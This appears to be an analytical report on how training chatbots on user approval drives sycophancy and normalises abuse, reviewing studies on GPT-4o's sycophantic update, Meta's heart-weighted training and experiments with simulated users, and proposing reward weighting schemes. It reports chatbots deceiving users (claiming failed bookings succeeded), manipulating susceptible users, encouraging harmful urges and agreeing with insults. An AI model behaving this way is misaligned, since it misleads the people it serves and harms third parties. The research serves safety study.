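Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had said they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either backed them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

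Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the source more and said they were more likely to return to it. In the live chats, talking to the sycophantic chatbot made people feel 25 per cent more in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received a sycophantic one.

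A user's rating of a sycophantic reply is suspect because the reply has already made him surer that he was right, and so surer that the chatbot was right to agree with him. Some participants called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

The experiments compared validation with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This supports McGlynn and colleagues' view that a chatbot can normalise abuse by failing to challenge it.

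In one study, a majority of people also chose sycophancy when they could compare. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

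However, more flattery doesn't always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one OpenAI model: one told to put accuracy first, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and one given no special instructions. About 400 people each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to improve their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they rated the two flattering versions no higher than the ordinary model. Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest difference, because only about 50 people used each version for each task. The ordinary model was also fairly agreeable already, siding with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one benchmark.

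If this holds for abusive remarks, rewarding approval may do harm mostly by penalising challenges. Users would then rate a chatbot that lets an insult pass about as highly as one that endorses it, and rate both above one that objects.

Records of people's actual choices give a more mixed picture. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of comparisons between replies. In each, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

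| Kind of claim the user made | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is justified, since a chatbot ought to agree with people who are right. The bottom row is probably the closest to an insult about women, and its results differ sharply between collections. Chatbot Arena's votes come from real users of a public website, while HH-RLHF used paid workers playing users, and Community Alignment used annotators from five countries in a project about diverse values. This pattern fits the conjecture that people are more biased when they judge replies to themselves. But the collections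 differ in many other ways, and some of these figures may be based on little more than 100 comparisons.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that upvoting a chatbot for agreeing when the user is right may still teach the model that agreement in general earns reward. If so, a user who upvotes a chatbot for confirming a correct date contributes a little to the problem, and a company could throw out every vote on abusive conversations and still train a chatbot that agrees with abuse.

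The best evidence on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a live chatbot comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average. Where there were signs that they had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgement, often with regret, ratings were well below average. Users seem to mark a chatbot down for harm once they notice it, and someone who has just been told he's right about women sees no harm in the reply.

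Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 artificial prompts, picking the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. The preference for such answers in raw ratings evidently need not carry over to a reward model that is also trained on other judgements. This may partly explain why *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which rated models from several developers, found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

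### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users and observed the results, which none of the studies above did. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with fresh conversations until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method learns directly from single votes, the kind apps collect, so they used no separate reward model.

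They built four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** A user describes an urge, for example to gamble, steal or hit someone, and likes encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage it. It told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to sell medicine from the pharmacy was clever.
- **Booking assistance.** The booking system fails, and the user, who can't see the error, dislikes hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking.
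- **Action advice.** A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- **Political questions.** A user's question gives away a political opinion. The chatbot already tended to agree, and learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

Williams and colleagues first simulated only users who rewarded the bad behaviour. Because this was unrealistic, in the therapy conversations they added users who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The researchers saw little sign of the effect fading at smaller shares.

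The other 98 per cent couldn't outvote the susceptible users because the two groups were rating different conversations, which is also why app-wide totals of upvotes and flags can mislead. The chatbot could please both groups by telling them apart.

It told them apart by a short profile at the start of each conversation, like the notes a chatbot might keep in its memory. Susceptible users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while the others' profiles suggested that they were independent. The researchers worried that this hint was too strong, so they tried other cues, with half the users susceptible. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned even faster. When the two groups had identical openings and no telling profile, it had to rely on what users said next and made more mistakes,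 behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

A chatbot wouldn't need a profile to learn when to agree with misogyny, because the insult itself shows what the user wants to hear.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the lies it recognised but missed some evasions. Training favoured these because they appeared in the remaining conversations that users liked best.

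In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. This is the more worrying failure for normalising replies, because many of them are borderline. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which made the problem harder to see.

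The researchers decided what their simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows how training on such votes affects a model, but not how many real people vote this way. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times the size of the Llama model. Real users supplied the approval in OpenAI's GPT-4o update and in Meta's experiment with heart reactions, and both cases are relevant to how far training can rely on approval.

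### Companion chatbots that play along

Companion chatbots were going along with abuse well before Williams and colleagues ran their experiment. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected over 30,000 screenshots of chats posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, mostly in forums about apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. They used a program to find messages with extreme sexual, violent or harassing content, and had GPT-4.1 classify the chatbots' answers. The chatbots played along with roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the sexual and violent messages and about 45 per cent of the harassment. When one user wrote that it was funny to laugh at minorities, for example, the chatbot answered, "I totally agree." The chatbots seldom refused or changed the subject.

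These percentages are rough because people post the screenshots they find striking, and because GPT-4.1's labels matched human judgement only 61 per cent of the time. "Playing along" also includes flirting, so many of the sexual cases may be roleplay that nobody would call abuse.

Chu and colleagues conclude that users start most of the harmful exchanges. In the first turn of the screenshots, users produced more extreme messages than chatbots in every category, though only narrowly for violence (662 to 623). From the second turn on, chatbots produced more in the categories of sexual content, violence and harassment, which may just mean they were answering in kind. A screenshot also starts wherever the user chose to crop it, so the conclusion is plausible but not certain.

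The study found that companion chatbots went along with abuse, but it can't show that ratings taught them to, because the researchers couldn't see how the companies trained them. Ratings may not have been the original cause. In 2021, Emily Dinan and colleagues described chatbots' tendency to agree with harmful things users say, which they called the "yea-sayer effect." The chatbots they studied, such as DialoGPT, had learned largely from online discussions, without any reward model built from users' upvotes. People often go along with one another in conversation, and a model that imitates conversations will do the same. Users' approval can then strengthen the habit.

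Some users enjoy harmful replies. When Chu and colleagues read the Reddit comments under screenshots of such replies, the most common theme was amusement. People who comment on Reddit aren't necessarily the people who vote in the app, but these commenters would probably upvote the replies.

### A company's evidence that users like safer chatbots

Researchers at Chai reported nearly the opposite in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). They assigned separate groups of new users to five chatbots and found that a moderated one was the most popular. They judged popularity by how many users came back after 30 days, and didn't measure ratings or delight.

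| Chatbot | Safety score | Returning users, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, trained on novels and other literature | 50.5% | – |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' edits, with unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then trained on all users' edits instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The all-edits chatbot, with unsafe replies blocked | 62.2% | +34.5% |

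Blocking unsafe replies brought more people back, which is good evidence against the idea that moderation always drives users away. But removing unsafe edits, which are users' corrections to the chatbot's replies, from the training data reduced the number of returning users by about as much as blocking had increased it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the best level of safety is somewhere in between. Five chatbots are too few to locate it, especially since they differ in several ways and the results have no margins of error.

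The researchers don't emphasise it, but the table also shows that training on all the users' edits lowered the safety score from 60.0 to 45.7, and that more people came back. An edit is a different signal from an upvote, but here feedback from real users made a live chatbot both less safe and more popular.

The safety score came from a program that detects toxic language. "They sure are" contains none, so a chatbot could have agreed with every insult and still scored well. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether users would stay with a chatbot that challenged them. The later experiments described here did not repeat it, since they recorded ratings, choices and stated intentions but did not check who came back a month later.

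## How much weight approval can carry beside a safety score

A company that wants to go on learning from upvotes can limit the damage by making them one score among several. It gives every reply a score for helpfulness, a *safety score* for how far the reply avoids harm, and an approval score that predicts whether users would like it. Then it multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

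total = h × helpfulness + s × safety + a × approval

The simplest way to limit the harm from user approval is to give it a small weight. The helpfulness and safety scores usually come from models trained on paid annotators' judgements, so a user who enjoys insults to women doesn't directly affect them.

A company could also set *a*, the weight on approval, to zero, but there are reasons not to. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta point out that annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not want what everyday users want. Han and colleagues write that "the true objective is not to satisfy an annotator" but to serve the people talking to the chatbot. Live ratings are also cheap and plentiful, since users give them while using the chatbot.

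Single clicks are cruder than an annotator's choice between two replies, but this seems to matter little. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired replies, kept one reply from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3 per cent less accurate at predicting people's preferences than one trained on the original pairs.

The argument for giving weight to user approval is strong for jokes, tone and clear explanations, where users are the best judges of what they like. It is much weaker for a reply that harms someone outside the conversation.

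### When the affirming reply wins

Suppose a user insults women, and the chatbot can either affirm the insult or challenge it. All the scores in this example are invented. The affirming reply scores 0.9 on approval and 0.2 on safety, and the challenging reply scores 0.3 and 0.9. Both are equally helpful, so helpfulness makes no difference. With a weight of 0.3 on safety, the rest of the totals are:

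- Affirming reply: 0.3 × 0.2 + a × 0.9 = 0.06 + 0.9a
- Challenging reply: 0.3 × 0.9 + a × 0.3 = 0.27 + 0.3a

The affirming reply scores higher when 0.6a is more than 0.21, so the weight on approval, a, must be above 0.35. For other scores, the threshold is the weight on safety times the challenging reply's lead on safety, divided by the affirming reply's lead on approval.

Staying below the threshold doesn't make approval harmless. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the effect of training depends on how far one reply leads the other in total score, and approval shrinks the challenging reply's lead long before reversing it. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, and β is 10, training has these results:

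| Weight on approval | Affirming reply's total | Challenging reply's total | Share of replies that affirm after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 43% |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 71% |

When approval has a weight of 0.3, the challenging reply still has the higher total, but the chatbot affirms the insult about four times as often as it would at a weight of zero.

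The threshold also depends on how well the safety model detects what is wrong with the affirming reply. If it detected only a mild fault and scored that reply 0.7 instead of 0.2, the threshold would drop from 0.35 to 0.1. If it detected only slurs and threats, it might score both replies 0.9, and then any weight on approval would give the affirming reply the higher combined score.

Helpfulness scores can lower the threshold too. If annotators find the challenging reply preachy and score it 0.2 lower on helpfulness, a helpfulness weight of 0.7 lowers its total score by 0.14, and the threshold falls to about 0.12.

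Approval is useful for choosing between replies that are equally safe. Another challenging reply, written more warmly, might score 0.6 on approval and 0.9 on safety. It would beat the blunter challenge at any positive weight on approval, and the affirming reply would beat it only if that weight passed 0.7. With no weight on approval, training would not favor the warmer challenge over the blunt one. This is a better argument for a small weight than the general point that annotators differ from users.

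### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues tried the weighted approach on Meta AI, a chatbot whose users could press and hold a reply to add a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of replies, but at Meta's scale that still produced plenty of data.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million examples from live conversations. They made sure 10 per cent of the examples had hearts and labelled every reply without one as 0. A reply that disgusted a user therefore got the same label as a reply to someone who never gives hearts. If one user in a hundred loved a normalising reply and the other 99 hated it, the reply would still look ten times better than average.

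Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals because users rarely put a heart on a refusal.

Han and colleagues tried to correct the bias against refusals by filtering the training data with a lightweight safety classifier. This barely helped, probably because removing harmful replies that received hearts still leaves in all the proper refusals that received none. They then gave up on major filtering, kept even the adversarial examples, and relied on the safety score to make up for the bias.

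Researchers trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, while the weight on heart reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then ran each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
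| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Rate of safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Rate of false refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain is solid, but the 9.7 per cent gain is less certain, with a margin of error from about 1 to 19 per cent.

Han and colleagues give the losses in helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent. Percentages of a reward model's score are hard to interpret, because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the standard formula for turning scores into preferences, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56 per cent of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52 per cent.

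Safety violations rose by more than a tenth in both versions trained on hearts, so the researchers are too generous when they say in their introduction that the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". They acknowledge later in the paper that safety got worse. They give no margin of error for the violations, so some of the rise could be chance. Tripling the weight on hearts didn't increase violations further, which makes it hard to tell from the results what weight would be safe. The researchers also don't report how often the chatbot excused or endorsed abuse.

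The goodbyes arose because users often add a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to have a heart as an average message. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye without reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. This is easy to spot in transcripts, but agreement with an insult is harder to notice because it can pass for friendliness.

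Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users are most likely to want someone on their side, such as after a fight with a girlfriend. The increase doesn't necessarily mean more harmful agreement, because much of it could come from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. One reply that the reward model scored highly answered a user about "thug life" in matching slang and urged them to choose a different path. A reply can evidently score well without endorsing what the user said, though this is a single example that the researchers picked.

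Meta's system also differed from the worked example, in which each reply receives competing safety and approval scores. Meta trained each objective on its own prompts, using adversarial prompts for safety and prompts from ordinary use for hearts. If a user in one of those ordinary conversations insulted women, only the hearts model would score the chatbot's possible replies, so training could favor an affirming reply at any hearts weight above zero. Safety training could prevent this only if its effects carried over from the adversarial prompts.

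Han and colleagues separated the prompts because a reward model scores most accurately on the kind of conversation it was trained for. But scoring every reply for safety would probably protect better against normalising replies, if the safety model could score ordinary chat accurately.

They also suggest replacing the plain sum with a rule that counts hearts only for replies that already score highly on helpfulness. They had the goodbyes in mind, but a company could set a similar minimum for safety. In the worked example, a minimum of 0.5 would give the affirming reply no credit for its popularity, while approval could still help decide between the two challenging replies.

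### The GPT-4o update

Meta's researchers chose their weights deliberately and published the results, while OpenAI released an update to all ChatGPT users and learned from it what giving approval too much weight could do.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

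OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

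The company hasn't published the weights, but Meta's figures show how adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. When Meta added hearts with a weight of 0.3, the weight on safety stayed at 0.3, but its share of the total fell from 30 per cent to 23.

OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the teams investigating the failure found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

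Before releasing the update, OpenAI made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried those on a small share of users in A/B tests. Users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and four employees told the *Times* that users were also more likely to come back to it every day.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI's account differs slightly. It says expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Either way, the company released HH because the users who tried it had liked it.

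OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user. The release process included no test for sycophancy, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A high safety score couldn't offset the influence of user approval here, because the score didn't measure the fault that users were rewarding. Such tests could also miss a chatbot that agrees with misogyny.

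Users who had not been in the test disliked the update almost immediately. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and then went back to the previous version. That version was somewhat sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, but OpenAI didn't want to lose the earlier update's gains in maths, science and coding.

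After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes invite users to try a model in an early trial. These promises mostly concern the decision to release a model and don't limit how much ratings can count in training.

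### What OpenAI has said about ratings since

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, describes one remedy, which was to score replies for sycophancy and use the score as a reward signal in training. This amounts to adding another term to the sum.

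This seems to have worked. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o model to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones.

But the same GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on difficult conversations involving threatening hate. The two models differed in many ways, so the sycophancy training may not have caused this. Still, a low sycophancy score shouldn't be treated as proof that a chatbot handles abuse well. A company that wants to prevent normalising replies needs a score that measures them.

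OpenAI still used ratings in GPT-5, but in another form. ChatGPT used a program called a router to choose which GPT-5 model would answer each message, and OpenAI trained the router partly on how often users preferred the replies.

In December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) in the *Wall Street Journal* story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. He reportedly thought that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on users' feedback and could now enjoy the benefits. One person who had worked on GPT-4o called the increase in use a "'wow' bump".

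Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reposted a longer version of the story, which describes the kind of signal Altman meant. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people loved them on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare models' answers. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

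OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and safety systems. But The Information reported, according to the AI news site The Decoder, that engagement metrics were taking precedence in OpenAI's post-training. Much of this reporting relies on unnamed sources, and none of it specifies how much weight OpenAI gives user feedback.

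OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes teaching the model the company's Model Spec through a large and varied set of worked examples. Its summary of the training data doesn't mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but such a summary can leave out a lot, so OpenAI may still use them as a reward signal.

A company that gives approval a small weight can change that weight whenever it likes, and users can't see the change. Altman's memo shows why a company might want to raise it. Approval makes a product popular, and OpenAI was losing ground to Google.

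### Waiting before asking users

OpenAI first explained the April update by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to change how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't say how it would measure that satisfaction.

Waiting before asking for ratings could help with some kinds of harm. In Anthropic's data on Claude, users gave low ratings where they had already acted on the chatbot's advice or judgement. A company that asked users a month later whether the advice had been good would learn things it can't learn from an instant thumbs-up.

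A company that asked users about replies again a month later would learn less about those that normalise harmful behaviour. A man whose chatbot told him that his girlfriend had provoked him may be just as pleased with the answer by then, particularly if he has come to believe it. The company won't ask his girlfriend, who may have suffered as a result.

A late answer is also hard to use in training. If somebody is satisfied after receiving 200 replies in a month, the company can't easily tell which replies made them satisfied. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays with the chatbot, can be much harder for a reward model to predict than hearts.

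### Whether retention is a safer target

Retention, meaning whether users come back, is the easiest long-term measure to collect because it doesn't require a survey. OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and reasons that they return because ChatGPT is useful.

Retention can also reward flattery, because people return to a chatbot that flatters them. The April update would have passed a retention test, since users in the A/B test came back to it more often. Chai's chatbot also kept more users after training on all their edits had made it less safe. Hearts also correlate with retention. Han and colleagues found that a user whose share of replies with hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. They chose hearts partly for this reason, so training on retention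 might well reward many of the same replies.

Chai, however, kept more users when it blocked unsafe replies, and complaints about the April update show that people can dislike a flattering chatbot even if a small test suggests otherwise. A longer test might have detected some of that dislike. These cases show that retention sometimes agrees with safety, but they don't give a company grounds for relying on it.

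Retention also has faults. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot too quick to end conversations. A retention target would presumably discourage that, but it could easily make a chatbot too reluctant to end them. The tone team complained, among other things, that the April update pushed too hard to keep the conversation going.

Heavy use isn't a reliable sign that people are doing well, either. OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it the most. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that use caused the harm. But a company that rewards frequent use would count these people among its successes, along with a man who comes back every evening to insult women and hear the chatbot agree.

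Companies also find it hard to limit the weight they give to retention because they need it to make money. In October 2025, after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### Using ratings only for evaluation

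A stricter policy is to take ratings out of the reward and use them only to test models. OpenAI does something like this with factual errors. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a false statement by an earlier model. It then checked whether Astra made any factual error in the same conversations, and whether it repeated the flagged error. Astra did better than its predecessor on both measures.

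In a test like this, the user only points out a case worth checking. The company decides what counts as a good answer, so being popular doesn't help a reply.

Users would flag few replies that normalise insults, so upvotes may be a better way to find them. A company could collect the most popular answers to messages that insult women and have trained reviewers check which ones endorse the insult, starting with the most upvoted.

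Ratings would still shape the chatbot if the company used them to decide which version to release. Han and colleagues propose blocking any new model that is predicted to receive fewer hearts. They would combine this with checks on safety, helpfulness and factuality, because hearts alone mainly capture a positive tone. But their reward model penalises proper refusals. A new version that was safer because it refused more, or challenged users more, could be blocked for receiving fewer predicted hearts even if it passed every safety check.

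The April update shows the same danger in the opposite case. HH had already passed the tests for intelligence and safety, and users' preferences then decided which candidate OpenAI released. Choosing the most popular of a few models still pushes a chatbot toward winning approval, though much less strongly than rewarding approval throughout training does.

A company could reduce this risk by letting ratings count against a model but never for it. If thumbs-down surged, it would delay a release until someone found the cause, but it wouldn't use thumbs-up to excuse a failed safety test or overrule testers who thought something was wrong. Staff would still need to review the thumbs-down before acting on them, since some would come from users the chatbot had rightly challenged.

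## Excluding harmful replies from reward whatever users say

Giving approval a small weight affects every reply alike. The company learns less from votes on jokes and explanations, and a popular reply that agrees with an insult still earns some reward. *Content-sensitive weighting* instead bases the weight of a user's rating on what the rated reply says, down to zero for harmful categories. An upvote on a good joke would still count in full, but upvotes on "They sure are" in response to an insult would not count, even if there were a thousand of them.

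McGlynn and colleagues recommend this in one short paragraph addressed to technology companies. They want companies to weight feedback so that approval doesn't reinforce replies that harm women and girls, and to publish the categories they exclude. They give no formula or list of categories. Researchers who train models for safety have developed several methods that would exclude harmful replies from reward, though they mostly used judgements from annotators or other models instead of the upvotes a chatbot company would have.

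### How this differs from a filter

A runtime filter checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks those it recognises as harmful. The filter doesn't change the model, which is still as likely to write an endorsement of rape, and the user will see one whenever the filter misses it. McGlynn and colleagues report that users of character apps share ways to get round the apps' filters, such as alternative spellings, on Reddit and Discord.

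Content-sensitive weighting doesn't block any replies. If the chatbot agrees with an insult today, the user still sees the reply and can upvote it, but the upvote doesn't make the next version more likely to agree with insults.

McGlynn and colleagues would rather change the model than rely on filters, because filters tend to check single messages for harms defined in advance. This is a fair criticism, but a company that excludes votes also needs a program to decide which ones, and it could easily use the same classifier for both jobs. The main advantage of exclusion is that its mistakes do less harm. When a filter wrongly blocks a reply, the user doesn't get an answer, whereas a wrong exclusion only loses the company one vote, and the user notices nothing. So a company can exclude votes on much weaker suspicion than it would need to block a reply.

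### Dropping or correcting votes

The simplest method is to drop the rated examples that fall into an excluded category before training the reward model. Let x be the conversation and y the reply. Each vote gets a weight, w:

w(x, y) = 0 if the category of (x, y) is on the excluded list, and 1 otherwise

The reward model then learns by minimising

sum over all votes of w(x, y) × (error in predicting the vote)

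The category has to depend on x as well as y, since "They sure are" is harmless without the message before it.

If developers drop the votes on harmful replies, the reward model has no data on those replies and may judge them from upvotes on harmless agreement about films or football. Meta's filter on its data from heart reactions also barely helped, because it left in refusals that had received no hearts.

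A company can correct votes instead of dropping them. SafeDPO, a method that *BSO* (2026) describes, does this for pairs in which each reply is labeled safe or unsafe. If people preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, the method swaps the two before training, so the safe reply counts as the winner. The equivalent for single votes would be to count an upvote on an excluded reply as a downvote.

Negative feedback on good replies needs correcting too. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in a large public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model read each follow-up message and judged how satisfied the user was. Some users had complained when the chatbot properly refused a request. The researchers found about 572 of these unjustified complaints in a dataset of 186,000 and corrected for them.

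This tiny correction raised how often the reward model preferred a refusal, on test cases where the chatbot ought to refuse, from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. But the model's accuracy on harmless requests that the chatbot ought to answer fell from 97 to 72 per cent.

For normalising replies, the counterpart of a refused user is someone who insults women and downvotes the chatbot for challenging them. A company that excluded upvotes on agreement but kept those downvotes would still be training its chatbot not to object. The result also qualifies the idea that wrongly excluding votes does little harm. Losing one vote has almost no effect, but a few hundred mistakes of the same kind can apparently change a reward model substantially.

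### Switching approval off below a safety score

A second method leaves the votes alone and changes how the company uses the approval score. In the weighted sum of helpfulness, safety and approval, it adds a switch, g:

total = h × helpfulness + s × safety + a × g × approval

g = 1 if safety ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Here τ is the minimum safety score at which approval counts, such as the 0.5 in the earlier worked example.

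The switch can fail if approval scores can be negative. Suppose they run from −1 for a reply that everyone would downvote to +1 for one that everyone would upvote. The switch changes the affirming reply's score from +0.8 to 0. The challenging reply is safe, so it keeps its score of −0.4, and the affirming reply still has the higher approval score. To avoid this, the company has to give excluded replies the lowest possible approval score or switch approval off for every reply in that conversation.

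*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the reward depends only on a safety score, apart from a format check. For harmless prompts, a score for doing the task replaces the safety score. This split balanced safety and needless refusals better than a single preference score for all prompts. If a company treated an insult to women as a harmful prompt, it would discard user votes on replies that agree with the insult, say nothing about it or challenge it. It would also lose the votes that distinguish a warm challenge from a preachy one.

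In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) found another weakness of a sharp cut-off. They trained models on the verdicts of a safety judge, a program that gives the probability that a reply is harmful. One version of the reward gave full marks to any reply with a probability below 50 per cent and nothing to any other reply. In both runs with this cut-off, harmful replies that the judge rated as very probably safe became more common. Such replies became rarer in all 11 runs that used the judge's probability that the reply was harmless as the reward, although in four of them the fall was too small to rule out chance.

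The likely reason is that a cut-off does not reward a model for making a reply any safer once it qualifies. A reply that the judge rates 49 per cent likely to be harmful gets the same reward as one rated 1 per cent. Adding users' approval to the reward would make this worse, because it would favour the most popular replies that only just qualify.

OpenAI avoids the cliff by multiplying. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward it used for safety-related prompts in training GPT-5:

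reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A reply with a severe violation scores 0 on safety and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a borderline reply loses part of its reward. A reply can also count as helpful by explaining a refusal and offering something better, so the chatbot can still earn reward when it can't do what the user asked.

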